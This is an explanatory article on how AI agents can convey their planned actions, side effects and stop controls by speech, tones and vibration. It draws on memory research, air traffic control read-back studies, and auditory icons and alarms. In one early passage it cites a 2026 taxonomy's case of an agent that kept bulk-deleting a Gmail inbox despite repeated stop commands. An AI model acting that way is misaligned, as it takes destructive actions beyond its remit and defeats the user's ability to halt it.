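# Communicating an AI agent's intended actions by voice and other low-bandwidth channels

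## What an agent has to tell and what a listener can take in

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software or devices. For example, an agent can book a restaurant table and may also send out the invitations, whereas a chatbot can list restaurants with a free table. People can give agents such tasks on a phone call, in a car or through smart glasses without a display, where the agent can inform them only through speech, tones or vibration. These low-bandwidth channels carry little information per second and leave nothing to look back at. Interface designers and people who work on AI safety are both concerned with how much of an agent's intentions a person can learn this way, and whether that person can still step in.

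An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands that make another program do something, such as send a message or make a payment. Its plan is the sequence of actions it intends to take. A side effect is a change an action makes beyond what the user asked for, such as a fee or a message to somebody else. An irreversible action is one that is impossible to undo or takes substantial money or effort to undo. Oversight is a person's ability to notice what an agent is doing or will do, judge it, and stop or change it in time.

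Users need to hear about an action in time to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how people and agents fail each other, has a category for failures that a user can see but has no real chance to stop before they take effect. Another category covers attempts to stop an agent that do not restore control. The paper's example is an agent running on the OpenClaw software that began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated stop commands. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns more generally in *Trustworthy agents* (2026) that an agent with less human oversight has more room to misread what its user meant and act on the misreading.

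### Four things to hear before an action

Before an agent acts, its user may need to hear what it will do, how sure it is, what else will change, and how to stop it. This list combines advice from several recent works on agent design, most of which were written with screens in mind.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf, distinguishes the full plan from a preview of the next step. It adds that designers must decide whether and how to show a plan that changes as the agent works. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues for explaining planned actions before execution, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences, so that the user can correct a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it.

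A percentage conveys only part of how sure an agent is. The same paper says explanations should also cover what the system does not know, what it assumes, which sources it relies on and where its output is most likely to be wrong. It warns that uncertainty can build up over a task with many steps. If nine steps each have a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is about 83%. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for agent design, says the agent should check the user's goal and constraints whenever the uncertainty could alter the outcome.

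An agent can easily leave out the side effects of an action when it describes what it intends to do. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has the agent choose at every point between continuing, halting and contacting a human. It contacts a human when its confidence in the next action falls below a set threshold, when the action has irreversible side effects such as transferring funds, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowance of reasoning steps. The message contains a reason, the context so far and the input the agent needs, but it has no separate field for side effects, even when they triggered the message.

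The study of computer-use agents found controls for stopping, pausing, taking over by hand and going back to an earlier step. On a screen these are buttons that stay visible, but a listener has to remember that the controls exist or be reminded of them.

*A2H* recommends minimal contact with the user, to avoid overload, while *Less Interaction But More Explanation* recommends more explanation. These aims conflict less on a screen, where a designer can put the detail in a panel that the user can open or ignore, whereas spoken detail takes up the listener's time even if they don't want it.

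### A flight moved from Thursday to Friday

Suppose a user says, "Move my Thursday flight to Friday." The agent finds a seat, works out what follows from a day's delay, and arrives at this plan:

| Planned action | Cost | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the Thursday seat | $75 fee | Only by buying a seat again, if one is left |
| Buy a Friday seat | $40 more than the old one | Only on the terms of the new fare |
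| Add a hotel night | $160 | No, the rate is non-refundable |
| Move two meetings | None | Yes, but the other people must change their calendars again |
| E-mail four people | None | No, though a second e-mail can correct the first |

The total is $275, of which only $115 is for the flight. The user asked for one change and would get nine, counting each meeting and e-mail separately. The agent is also guessing that the user needs a hotel night, since they may have a friend to stay with. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) says that people should retain control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. Most people would want to know about a hotel night before paying for it, even if few would call it high-stakes. On a screen, the user can look over the table above in a few seconds.

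### How fast speech carries information

People read silently faster than they talk. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, below the 300 that textbooks used to give. Reading aloud averages 183 words a minute, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180. At 150 words a minute, an agent could say 50 words in 20 seconds, and would need 13 minutes and 20 seconds to read out a 2,000-word log of each step it took.

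Playing the speech faster helps up to a point. In *A Lingering Question Addressed*, Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) had the same people read texts silently and listen to matched ones at different speeds. Comprehension held up at 270 words a minute and fell steeply at 315, and the participants' own silent reading averaged 269. People can therefore follow speech about as fast as they read, which is faster than ordinary talk. But even at 270 words a minute, an agent can say only 90 words in 20 seconds and needs more than seven minutes to read out the log. Dense material may also need a slower pace. Brysbaert cites work on radio news that put the ideal at 170 words a minute for dense messages and 190 for lighter ones.

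The larger difference is that readers set their own pace and can go back over a passage, whereas listeners, as Brysbaert notes, have very little control over the speed and cannot return to a part they misheard. Readers can also scan for particular words, at 650 words a minute by one older estimate that Brysbaert reports. At that rate, a reader could get through the log in about three minutes, and one looking for dollar signs may need less time. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* (2021) notes that the sounds of speech come one at a time and that each is gone once the speaker stops making it, so a listener cannot scan them.

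Switching to a terser language would apparently not get round this. Christophe Coupé and three colleagues recorded 15 short texts about daily situations in 17 languages, each read aloud by ten native speakers, and measured the syllables per second and the information in each syllable. A syllable carries more information when it is harder to predict from the one before. One bit is a choice between two equally likely candidates, two bits a choice among four, and five bits a choice among 32. Languages with more informative syllables were spoken more slowly, so all 17 conveyed roughly 39 bits per second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. This figure measures how unpredictable the syllables are, not how useful they are. For example, "Shall I go ahead?" takes about a second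 to say, and the answer settles a single yes or no.

Tones and vibrations carry far less information than speech. In experiments in the 1950s, Irwin Pollack found that listeners could reliably tell apart only about six pitches, or 2.5 bits per tone. The limit for loudness was about five levels. Frank Geldard placed vibrators on people's chests and found that a good observer could identify about four strengths, five durations and seven positions. Varying several properties at once helps, but with diminishing returns. Tones that differed in six ways reached 7.2 bits, or about 150 distinguishable sounds, but speech delivers roughly that much information in a fifth of a second. Users must also learn beforehand what each signal means. A buzz on the wrist can signal that the agent needs attention, but not that the matter is a hotel room or that the room costs $160.

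### How much a listener can hold

Listeners can store little of a message to go over afterwards, because working memory, the mental system that holds information while a person uses it, is small. *The value of a simple theory of working memory* (Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott, 2024) compares the best-known estimate of its capacity, George Miller's "seven, plus or minus two" from 1956, with the work of Nelson Cowan, who argues that adults can hold only three to five separate things in mind at once. Design advice still uses seven. A speaker cited it in *Applying Trust, Scale, and Usability Factors to Standardize Voice Agent Web Integration* (2026), a session at W3C, the main standards body for the web, but warned that people with impaired memory manage far fewer.

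Psychologists call a unit of remembered information a chunk, and what counts as one chunk depends on what the listener already knows. "IBM" is three letters but one chunk to anyone who has heard of the company. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, review evidence that people recall about three or four chunks, and that a similar limit seems to apply to whole groups of items. In one study they cite, people who heard or read lists of unrelated sentences could recall about three or four sentences, with some 80% of the words in each. A listener will therefore probably remember the gist of a plan but may well lose a figure such as a price, because it could be among the missing fifth of the words.

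People quickly forget the exact wording of what they hear. Alan Baddeley's *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (2021) recounts his theory that the sound leaves a trace in memory that decays unless the person keeps repeating it, aloud or silently. Longer words take longer to repeat, so people remember fewer of them. When asked to repeat five words immediately, people got about 90% right if the words had one syllable each and about 50% right if they had five. *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory* (Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan, 1975) found that the number of words a person can read in about two seconds predicts their memory span.

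The two seconds are approximate. *How do subvocal rehearsal and general attentional resources contribute to verbal short-term memory span?* (2015) measured spans of 4.7 heard words when the words had two syllables and 4.2 when they had four. At the speeds participants could say the words, those spans last about 1.4 and 2.0 seconds. Mattys, Baddeley and Trenkic (2017), in *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?*, concluded that speed of repetition does not adequately explain why Mandarin speakers have longer spans than English speakers. This casts some doubt on the explanation, but not on the span of four or five unrelated words. Ordinary sentences are easier to remember because each word helps with the next, though prices, times and surnames get little of that help.

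A listener may remember the items they heard but lose track of which belongs to what. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and then tested them on one word picked at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. He did not test prices, but if prices behave like words, a user who has just heard "seventy-five, forty and a hundred and sixty" is more likely to attach the $160 to the wrong item than to forget having heard it.

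The user also has to think while holding all this in memory. Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked students to solve reasoning problems while repeating strings of digits. Students repeating eight digits took about 50% longer, but their error rate stayed at around 5%. This suggests that people under load can still reason accurately but do it more slowly, and a user with only a few seconds to object needs to be both accurate and fast.

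Word order can reduce the load on a listener's memory. The phone-menu line "press 2 for the pediatric nurse" makes callers remember a number before they know whether they want it. The speaker at the W3C session reversed the order, putting the destination first and the key after a pause. By the same reasoning, "the hotel night costs $160" is better than "$160 for the hotel night", though nobody at the session tested either form.

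### Establishing that the message got through

A well-ordered message can still fail to reach the listener. *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991), gives the standard account of how people deal with this. Grounding is the process by which speaker and listener come to believe, together, that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and the message has not been communicated until then. The listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words correctly, may have heard the words without understanding what the speaker meant, or may have understood.

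An agent can tell little from an "okay" at the end of a 20-second announcement. The user may have followed everything, may have heard "non-refundable" without realizing that the $160 can't be recovered, or may only have noticed that the voice had stopped. Silence is even weaker evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that makes sense only if the listener followed, rather than assuming they have been understood until somebody complains. They look for more evidence when more is at stake, so a non-refundable room calls for better evidence than a meeting the user can move back.

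When exact details matter, people repeat them. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers said the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Speakers also split long details into instalments and wait for the listener to repeat each one. In one call that Clark and Brennan transcribe, a man gives his address as 49 Skipton Place, the other person repeats "forty-one", and he corrects it immediately. If he had given his name, address and postcode all at once, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

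The effort such checking takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare media by their properties, including whether the partners can see each other and whether a message remains available for review. The telephone has neither property, and neither does a voice agent on glasses or in a car. An answering machine does keep the message, and a voice agent could offer something similar with a simple command that replays the last announcement, although the replay would take as long as the original. People tend to choose the way of checking that takes the two partners the least combined effort. On a screen, the user can check a price with a second glance. With a voice agent, the user has to interrupt, ask and wait, so many will probably let a doubtful detail pass.

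A question at the end does not guarantee understanding either. The W3C session noted that clicking "yes" can become muscle memory, and recommended that before an irreversible action a system should ask people to show that they understand it, for instance by picking the correct outcome from a list. A spoken list would itself take up some of the listener's limited working memory. Confirming the flight plan in instalments would take five exchanges, one for each row of the table, where the user had expected to say one sentence. Some professions accept the longer exchange and require a read-back, in which the person who receives an instruction repeats it to the person who gave it, so that either can catch an error before anyone acts.

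## Air traffic control: repeating an instruction before acting on it

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft mainly by radio, and they rely on read-backs to check that pilots have heard them correctly. The controller gives an instruction, such as "descend and maintain one one thousand", which means 11,000 feet. The pilot repeats the altitude and adds the aircraft's call sign, its name on the radio. The controller then listens for mistakes and corrects them, a step known as the hearback. A pilot who answers "one zero thousand" has made a read-back error. If the controller doesn't correct it, which is a hearback error, the pilot will probably descend 1,000 feet too far.

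An AI agent would take the pilot's role, because it carries out the instruction, and its user would take the controller's. The user would therefore have to notice any mistakes when the agent repeats the instruction. Recordings of real radio traffic give an idea of how good trained controllers are at this.

### Few errors, but many of them missed

In the 1990s Kim Cardosi led a series of studies of taped radio exchanges between pilots and controllers for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. In one study, a former controller and two pilots reviewed about 48 hours of tape from ten airport towers and found 8,444 messages of substance, such as permission to land. Pilots read back 28% of these messages in full and 37% in part. They answered another 27% with a bare acknowledgement such as "roger", and 7% with only a click of the microphone.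 They made 19 read-back errors, or about one in every 290 read-backs, and controllers missed seven of them.

Nineteen errors are too few to give a reliable percentage, but the other studies found the same pattern. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) reports that controllers corrected 66% of read-back errors on average. They corrected 50% on the frequencies for taxiing aircraft and 89% en route (between airports).

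These counts leave out every pilot who misheard an instruction and said only "roger", because the tape contains no error to find. To learn more about such cases, Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports that pilots and controllers had sent voluntarily to a US safety reporting system between 1991 and 1996. The reports show how errors happen but not how common each kind is, because people mostly report errors that had consequences. A missing read-back contributed to 25% of the reported errors. In one case, a crew asked to fly directly to a navigation point and the controller answered "unable". One pilot heard "when able", and the other acknowledged with only the flight number.

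Controllers miss read-back errors partly because they don't expect them. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, and people tend to hear what they expect. Controllers are also often planning their next message while the pilot is still talking. One controller missed an error while briefing a replacement and listening to a supervisor's update. In another case, a controller told a crew to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn after passing 3,000. The crew read back 13,000 and 2,000. The controller and a trainee noticed the wrong altitude for the turn but not the wrong altitude for the climb. People using an agent that is nearly always right would probably also stop expecting errors and miss some.

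### How much one message should contain

In Cardosi's 1993 study of en-route traffic, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. They had about eight times as many errors per message as shorter ones. A long message offers more chances for a slip, but perhaps only three times as many, since 78% of the messages contained one or two pieces of information.

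In the tower study, length made little difference. Pilots near an airport can predict much of what a controller will tell them because they know the standard procedures, hear the instructions to other aircraft and, in some cases, know the airport well. This suggests that unexpected information is the main burden. In the flight example, someone who has changed flights before will expect to pay a fare difference but may not expect a hotel night.

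Pilots can also get an instruction wrong because they expected a different one. One tower controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, and the pilot read back 16 right, apparently the runway the pilot had expected. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to stress anything that differs from what they told the pilot earlier, for instance by saying the new runway twice.

Two later FAA studies counted the topics in each message, such as altitude, heading, speed or radio frequency. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) used 50 hours of tape from controllers who handle aircraft arriving at and leaving busy airports. Pilots made errors after 3.8% of messages with one topic, 6.1% with two, 8.5% with three and 25.7% with four. Longer messages led to more errors only among arriving aircraft. Pilots preparing to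 land have checklists to complete and equipment to set, so they may have had less attention to spare, as a user who is driving would.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analysed 51 hours of en-route radio traffic from 2006. Besides counting the topics in each message, it gave the message a complexity score, with a point for nearly every digit and for each "anchor" word that tells the pilot what the digits mean. "Four thousand" scores two, while "three thousand five hundred" scores four because it takes longer to say and leaves more to remember. A change of radio frequency that Cardosi had counted as one or two pieces of information scored six. Pilots repeated 72% of messages perfectly when the score was three or less, but under 15% when it was seven or more.

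Of 3,799 read-backs, 67.4% had omissions but no other fault, and 4% contained a substituted or transposed item, such as a wrong digit. A higher complexity score led to more omissions but had no statistically significant effect on substitutions and transpositions. More topics led to more of both kinds of error. Pilots seem to cope with a wordy instruction by leaving out words they don't need, whereas a second or third topic makes them more likely to get something wrong.

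Prinzo and colleagues recommend at most three topics per transmission, one fewer than the four instructions Cardosi and colleagues allowed. In the 2006 data, errors tripled between three topics and four, which fits this limit. But in the later study, substitutions and transpositions had already increased with the second topic, and 84% of the controllers' messages had only one, so three is better treated as a maximum than as a target. Prinzo and colleagues also recommend giving a route in a separate message and spelling out unfamiliar place names.

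Instructions are also harder to read back correctly when they are spoken faster. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, the same controller read the same complex instructions at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of instructions led to a read-back error or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute. Listeners in the work of Kuperman and colleagues could follow ordinary texts at 270 words a minute, so people apparently have trouble with exact figures at speeds where they can still follow the general meaning.

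### Why later studies report more errors

At first sight, pilots seem to have become much worse at read-backs between the 1990s and 2006:

| Tapes | Messages with a full read-back | Read-backs with a fault | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, 1990s | 28% | Under 1% | Saying something different from the instruction |
| Arrivals and departures, 2003–04 | 83% | 6% | Also leaving out numbers, places and some anchor words |
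| En route, 2006 | 81% | 71% | Also leaving out any anchor word, and some slang |

Most of the difference comes from the scoring. Nearly 98% of the en-route read-backs with omissions lacked only an anchor word, such as "point" in a radio frequency, and 53 of the 3,799 read-backs lacked a digit. Even the 4% with substitutions or transpositions included slang, such as "nineteen nothing" for "one one niner point zero". In the 2006 study, Prinzo and colleagues note that more lenient scoring would have cut their error rate from 6% to 1.3%. Their tapes also came only from busy periods, whereas half of the tower tapes came from moderately busy ones. Researchers also find more errors when pilots repeat more of what they hear.

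Strict scoring also makes controllers look worse. In the 2006 study, they left 665 of 723 errors (92%) uncorrected. They corrected only eight of the 461 omissions, many of which were probably harmless, but they also corrected only 38 of the 128 errors in which the pilot substituted a number. Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers may save their corrections for errors that could affect safety or the flow of traffic. Controllers can also see on radar what the aircraft does.

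### When the instruction itself is wrong

A pilot can repeat an instruction correctly and still do the wrong thing if the controller misspoke. Cardosi and colleagues use the term "hearback type II error" for cases where the pilot reads the instruction back correctly and the controller doesn't notice their own mistake in it. They found 73 reports of such errors, 18% of all the errors in their sample, and in 32% of them aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. In one of them, the controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50. Another controller said "right" instead of "left", and a third cleared an aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet when they meant to tell a different aircraft to descend to 5,000.

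A read-back is poorly suited to catching an instruction the controller didn't mean to give. It lets the controller check what the pilot heard against what the controller said, but only the controller can tell whether that was what they meant. A correct read-back gives them a second chance to notice the slip, but it also sounds exactly like the reply they were expecting. Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to check each read-back against their written notes on the flight. This fails if the notes contain the same mistake. In one case, a controller gave one aircraft an altitude meant for another and also entered it in the first aircraft's data on the screen.

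The same would happen with an agent. Suppose the user in the flight example says "Friday" but means Saturday. The agent accurately reads back, "Moving your Thursday flight to Friday", and the user may well agree. The agent could do better by adding a consequence of the request, such as "so you'll land two days before your Sunday meeting", which gives the user a new fact to compare with what they want. This may not always work, since the type II errors include a few cases in which a pilot announced a plan that should have alarmed the controller but did not.

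A read-back also leaves out side effects, because it repeats only what was in the request. A pilot told to descend to 11,000 feet adds little to that instruction, but an agent may add a good deal to a request. If the agent plans to add a hotel night the user didn't mention, repeating the user's sentence won't reveal it.

### Software that listens for errors

Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a program that transcribes the controller and the pilot, matches each instruction with its read-back, extracts the commands and values, and alerts the controller if they differ. But many differences don't matter. In 150 exchanges at New York's JFK airport, controllers accepted read-backs that changed the order of the items or left out the direction of a turn.

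The team then tested a simple rule on 220 instructions to stop short of a runway. When repeating them back, pilots had left out all or part of 21, and the rule would have caught 19 of these omissions. It would also have raised 18 false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts would have been wrong.

Two systems from 2026 use language models instead. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model examples of similar exchanges and a smaller classifier's prediction before the model checks a read-back. The system classified 91% of 1,140 exchanges correctly and corrected 97% of the faulty read-backs. But it worked from transcripts by trained controllers, so it did not have to deal with radio noise, and the researchers had created the faulty read-backs by altering correct ones.

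Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, used a model that processes audio directly. It made about 17 errors for every 100 words it transcribed. In a separate test on 56 written samples, it extracted every call sign, command and value correctly in only 21, though Chung attributes much of this to inconsistent labels in the test data. He demonstrates the read-back check itself only on individual examples. He also cites an earlier comparison in which people detected read-back errors with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system did so with 59.9%. Both 2026 systems use fairly small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

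Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because real errors are rare. About half of the exchanges in the *SCOPE* test were correct read-backs, compared with more than 99% in real traffic. If one read-back in 100 is wrong and the detector misjudges 1% of the correct ones, it will raise about as many false alarms as there are errors to catch.

Better software does not solve the problem of the mistaken instruction either. To correct a read-back, *SCOPE* copies the controller's instruction and moves the call sign to the end, so if the controller gave the wrong altitude, the correction repeats it. An agent that compared its plan with the user's request would have the same weakness. It could find a step that the user had not asked for, but to detect a mistake in the request itself, it would need other information, such as the user's calendar.

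### What carries over to an untrained user

None of these studies tested untrained listeners. Unlike them, controllers share a fixed vocabulary with pilots, can check a radar screen and written notes, and listen to read-backs as part of their job. One controller complained of losing certification after missing a single read-back in a busy period. There is also usually time to correct an error. Chen and colleagues estimate that only one read-back error in about 407,000 at US towers leads to an aircraft entering a runway without permission. A user who misses the words "hotel night" may have only a few seconds before the agent pays for it.

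The limit on topics probably does carry over, since it comes from the limits of working memory, which training does not remove. An untrained user may even need a lower limit. The plan in the flight example has five rows, too many for one message. The agent could combine the cancelled seat and the new one into one statement that changing flights costs $115. It could then raise the hotel separately, as controllers are supposed to do with a route, and deal with the meetings and e-mails last.

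Spoken numbers need labels, even between professionals. One controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot meant altitudes, 31,000 and 27,000 feet, and descended too close to another aircraft. An agent that says "one sixty for Friday" could be misunderstood in a similar way, so "the hotel costs a hundred and sixty dollars" is clearer. Pilots can leave out a word like "point" when giving a radio frequency because they and controllers both know the format, but an agent and its user have no such shared format.

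It is also less clear who should repeat the message. When the agent repeats a request, the user learns that the agent heard it. When the agent announces that it will book a hotel night, the new information goes from the agent to the user, so by the logic of the read-back the user should repeat it. Few people are likely to do so unprompted. Clark and Brennan describe callers to directory enquiries who repeated telephone numbers, but those callers had asked for the numbers and were about to use them. Even pilots, who know what a misheard instruction can lead to, repeated nothing after about a third of the tower messages.

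## Non-speech sounds: the ARKola factory experiment and later designs

Short sounds take less time than a spoken read-back, and people can hear them while driving or doing something else. For example, an agent could tick quietly while it works, so its user doesn't have to ask whether it is still busy. In the 1980s the designer William Gaver began adding everyday sounds to computer interfaces for purposes like this. One of his experiments illustrates what listeners notice and miss.

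### The ARKola experiment

*Effective sounds in complex systems* (1991) describes ARKola, a simulated soft-drink factory that Gaver built with his colleagues Smith and O'Shea. Its nine machines did jobs such as supplying raw materials, capping bottles and shipping them, and each machine had an on/off switch and a speed control. Two people ran the factory from separate rooms and talked over an audio and video link. Each could see and control only half of it, according to *Using sonification*. They had to make a profit by shipping bottles without wasting materials, and Gaver's team watched people do this with and without sound.

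Stephen Brewster describes the factory's sounds in a doctoral thesis on interface sounds. Each machine made a noise that suited its job, such as clinking for the bottle dispenser, and the rhythm followed the machine's speed. A splash meant that liquid was spilling, and smashing glass meant that bottles were being lost. Up to 14 sounds could play at once, so each one pulsed once a second, leaving gaps for the others to be heard.

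Participants remembered what the sounds meant. They used the rhythms to check individual machines and the overall mix of sounds to judge whether the factory was running well. They could also hear machines they couldn't see, which gave the two partners something to talk about.

The sound of smashing glass was so compelling that partners sometimes rushed to stop it without finding out the cause, or while ignoring more serious problems. People also sometimes failed to notice when a machine broke down or ran out of materials, because its sound just stopped. Vickers (2013), in *Lemma 4*, cites a possible reason from work on background sound, that people stop noticing sounds they expect. This makes them less likely to notice when one stops, particularly while a dozen others continue.

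An agent that ticks while it works and goes quiet when it crashes would have the same weakness. The result would be a silent failure, in which a task stops or goes wrong without the user knowing. Silence would also be ambiguous, because the agent goes quiet when it finishes too.

Accounts differ on whether the sounds made the factory more productive. *Using sonification* reports that pairs made more cola with sound. But *About the importance of auditory alarms* (Rauterberg, 1998) says that Gaver's team described only general impressions and did not show that sound improved performance. The team's abstract reports "observations" and gives no output figures. ARKola is therefore better evidence of what people can hear than of how much the sounds help them.

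### Replacing silence with an alert

Rauterberg ran a controlled test of the same idea. Eight computer science students operated a simulated assembly line with eight machining centres and eight robots, about half of which fitted on the screen. Each student worked for 20 minutes with sound and 20 minutes without, and half started with sound. They had to find broken machines and enter the right repair codes. When a machine broke down, an alert specific to the fault replaced its normal sound, so listeners could notice the alert as well as the absence of the normal sound.

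| Average per student | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity score | 70 | 65 |
| Status reports requested | 17 | 23 |
| Correct repairs | 36 | 36 |
| Incorrect repairs | 16 | 9 |

The differences in productivity and status reports were statistically significant. The difference in incorrect repairs was not, though eight students are too few to rule out a real difference. Sound apparently saved the students some checking but did not help them choose the right repair. Similarly, a user who can hear that an agent is working may ask about it less often but be no better able to tell whether it is doing the right thing.

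The students had no other task, but an agent's user usually will have one. *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring* reports that people who monitored a process while doing arithmetic intervened more appropriately when they heard a continuous sound. The sound did not significantly slow their arithmetic. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016), participants completed an average of 131 calculations with a visual display, 127 with alerts and 125 with continuous sound. However, most such research adds sound to a screen. *SonOpt* (2022), on listening to optimization software, cites evidence that experts prefer the two together to either alone, but someone wearing glasses without a display has only the sound.

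### Auditory icons, earcons, spearcons and sonification

The noises in ARKola are auditory icons, which Gaver defines in *The SonicFinder, An Interface That Uses Auditory Icons* as everyday sounds that convey computer events by analogy with everyday events. His SonicFinder added them to the Apple Macintosh. Selecting a file made a wooden tap, and selecting a folder made a papery one. Larger objects made deeper sounds. Deleting something sounded like smashing dishes. Copying sounded like pouring liquid into a container, and the pitch rose as the copy neared completion, so users could hear roughly how much was left.

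People are good at recognizing everyday sounds. In one experiment that Brewster describes, they matched some sounds to their sources with up to 95% accuracy, though they sometimes mistook walking for hammering. But someone can recognize a sound and still misunderstand the event. A program called ShareMon played knocking when another person connected to the user's computer and footsteps while that person copied files. During a normal file transfer, one user recognized both sounds but concluded that the visitor was stuck outside, pacing because the computer wasn't responding.

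Many actions also have no natural sound, such as searching a database (Brewster's example) or changing an airline fare. For these, a designer can use an earcon, a short abstract tone pattern that listeners have to learn. Related earcons can share features. In one proposed scheme, every error has the same rhythm, a tune added to that rhythm marks the type of error, and a change of instrument identifies the particular error. A listener who recognizes only the rhythm still learns that something has gone wrong.

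Brewster, Wright and Edwards found in *An Evaluation of Earcons for Use in Auditory Human-Computer Interfaces* that people recognized earcons better than unstructured bursts of sound, and musical timbres better than simple tones. Non-musicians did as well as musicians with musical timbres, according to Brewster's thesis. He later gave each of 27 positions in a four-level menu its own earcon. *Using non-speech sounds to provide navigation cues* reports that people correctly identified where they were 81.5% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. In a similar experiment, people placed earcons they had never heard in the right part of the menu more than 90% of the time, so they had learned the system and not just the individual sounds.

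An error rate of almost one in five is tolerable in a menu, where the user can go back, but not for a payment. Listeners also have trouble when earcons overlap. When researchers played up to four at once, people identified fewer than two. An agent running several tasks would therefore need to play its earcons one after another.

Bruce Walker and his colleagues introduced spearcons in 2006 to make such sounds easier to learn. A spearcon is a spoken phrase that software speeds up without raising its pitch, so much that it may no longer be recognizable as speech. The listener recognizes its overall sound pattern instead. Palladino and Walker found in 2007 that people learned spearcons faster than earcons. Software can also produce spearcons from any text, whereas somebody has to compose an earcon. But a spearcon works well only if the listener already knows the phrase. A user could learn one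 for "waiting for you", which an agent would use every day, but would probably not understand one for the name of an unfamiliar hotel.

Continuous sonification turns changing data into a changing sound. In an early example that Brewster cites, researchers sped up seismometer recordings until they were audible, and listeners could tell earthquakes from underground nuclear tests in more than 90% of cases. Designers usually have to choose which property of the sound stands for which quantity, and the choice can be arbitrary. *Mappings and Metaphors in Auditory Displays* gives the example of whether a higher voltage should make a sound richer or less rich. If an agent's hum rose in pitch during a booking, one user might think the booking was nearly finished and another that the price was going up.

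### Hospital alarms

Hospitals have long used sounds that staff have to learn. Rauterberg cites a 1993 study by Momtahan and colleagues in which nurses could identify only 9 to 14 of the 23 alarms in their own intensive care unit, and operating-room staff could identify 10 to 15 of 26. Momtahan and colleagues blamed poorly designed sounds and poor training.

To bring some order to medical alarms, the 2006 edition of the international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, offered manufacturers a set of short melodies, in effect earcons. Each stood for a type of problem, such as trouble with the heart, breathing or drug delivery, or an equipment failure. Melodies had three notes for medium priority and five for high. But they shared a rhythm and differed mainly in pitch, although earcon designers regard rhythm as the most prominent feature of a sound. Wee and Sanderson reported in 2008 that nurses still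 confused some of the melodies after two training sessions. Sanderson and other colleagues had already found that listeners could hardly tell two melodies apart when they overlapped.

In 2020 an amendment to the standard added auditory icons, including a heartbeat for heart problems and rattling pills for drug delivery. A short abstract sound accompanies each icon and indicates how urgent the problem is. In tests led by the psychologist Judy Edworthy, participants had recognized such icons more easily than the melodies. A nurse who hears the heartbeat learns only what kind of problem there is, and has to look at the monitor to find out the patient's heart rate.

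Recognizable sounds do not help much if most of the alarms are false. Barbara Drew and colleagues reported in 2014 that monitors in five intensive care units sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. They checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. Staff who hear so many alarms may respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue.

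Laboratory work suggests this reaction is fairly general. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true. At that rate, someone hearing Drew's heart-rhythm alarms would respond to about one in nine. Agents could easily cause the same problem. If an agent plays a warning before every routine payment, its user will probably have stopped listening by the time an unexpected hotel room comes up. Gaver wanted auditory icons to be unobtrusive and only rarely meant them to signal a critical situation. An agent needs both unobtrusive sounds and critical warnings, and they should be easy to tell apart.

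### A supercomputer's activity as dance music

*Real-Time, EDM-Inspired Sonification of the Activity of a Supercomputer* (Alunno and Bientinesi, 2026) describes an attempt at continuous monitoring by ear. The system turns the activity of Kebnekaise, a Swedish supercomputer, into electronic dance music, a style Alunno and Bientinesi chose because it is repetitive and people already listen to it for hours. Kebnekaise has 95 nodes (separate machines) in ten groups, and each group controls one layer of the music, such as the kick drum, the bass or a voice.

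New data arrive every 15 seconds. More running processes produce more beats, heavier memory use makes the pitch rise through the pattern, and more data traffic adds echo. If a group becomes almost idle, its instrument plays a single echoing note and stays silent until the next update. This partly solves the problem in ARKola because inactivity now has a sound, but a listener who misses the note hears only silence.

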